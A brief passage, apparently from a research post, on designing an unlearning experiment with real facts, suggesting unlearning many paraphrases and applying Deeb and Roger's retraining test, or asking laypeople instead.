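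If the experiment has to use real, well-known facts, unlearning is the fallback. The experimenter should unlearn many paraphrases of each fact and then run Deeb and Roger's retraining test, although a single drug's side effects may not be independent enough of each other for that test. For a few dozen such facts, asking laypeople is probably cheaper and more convincing.
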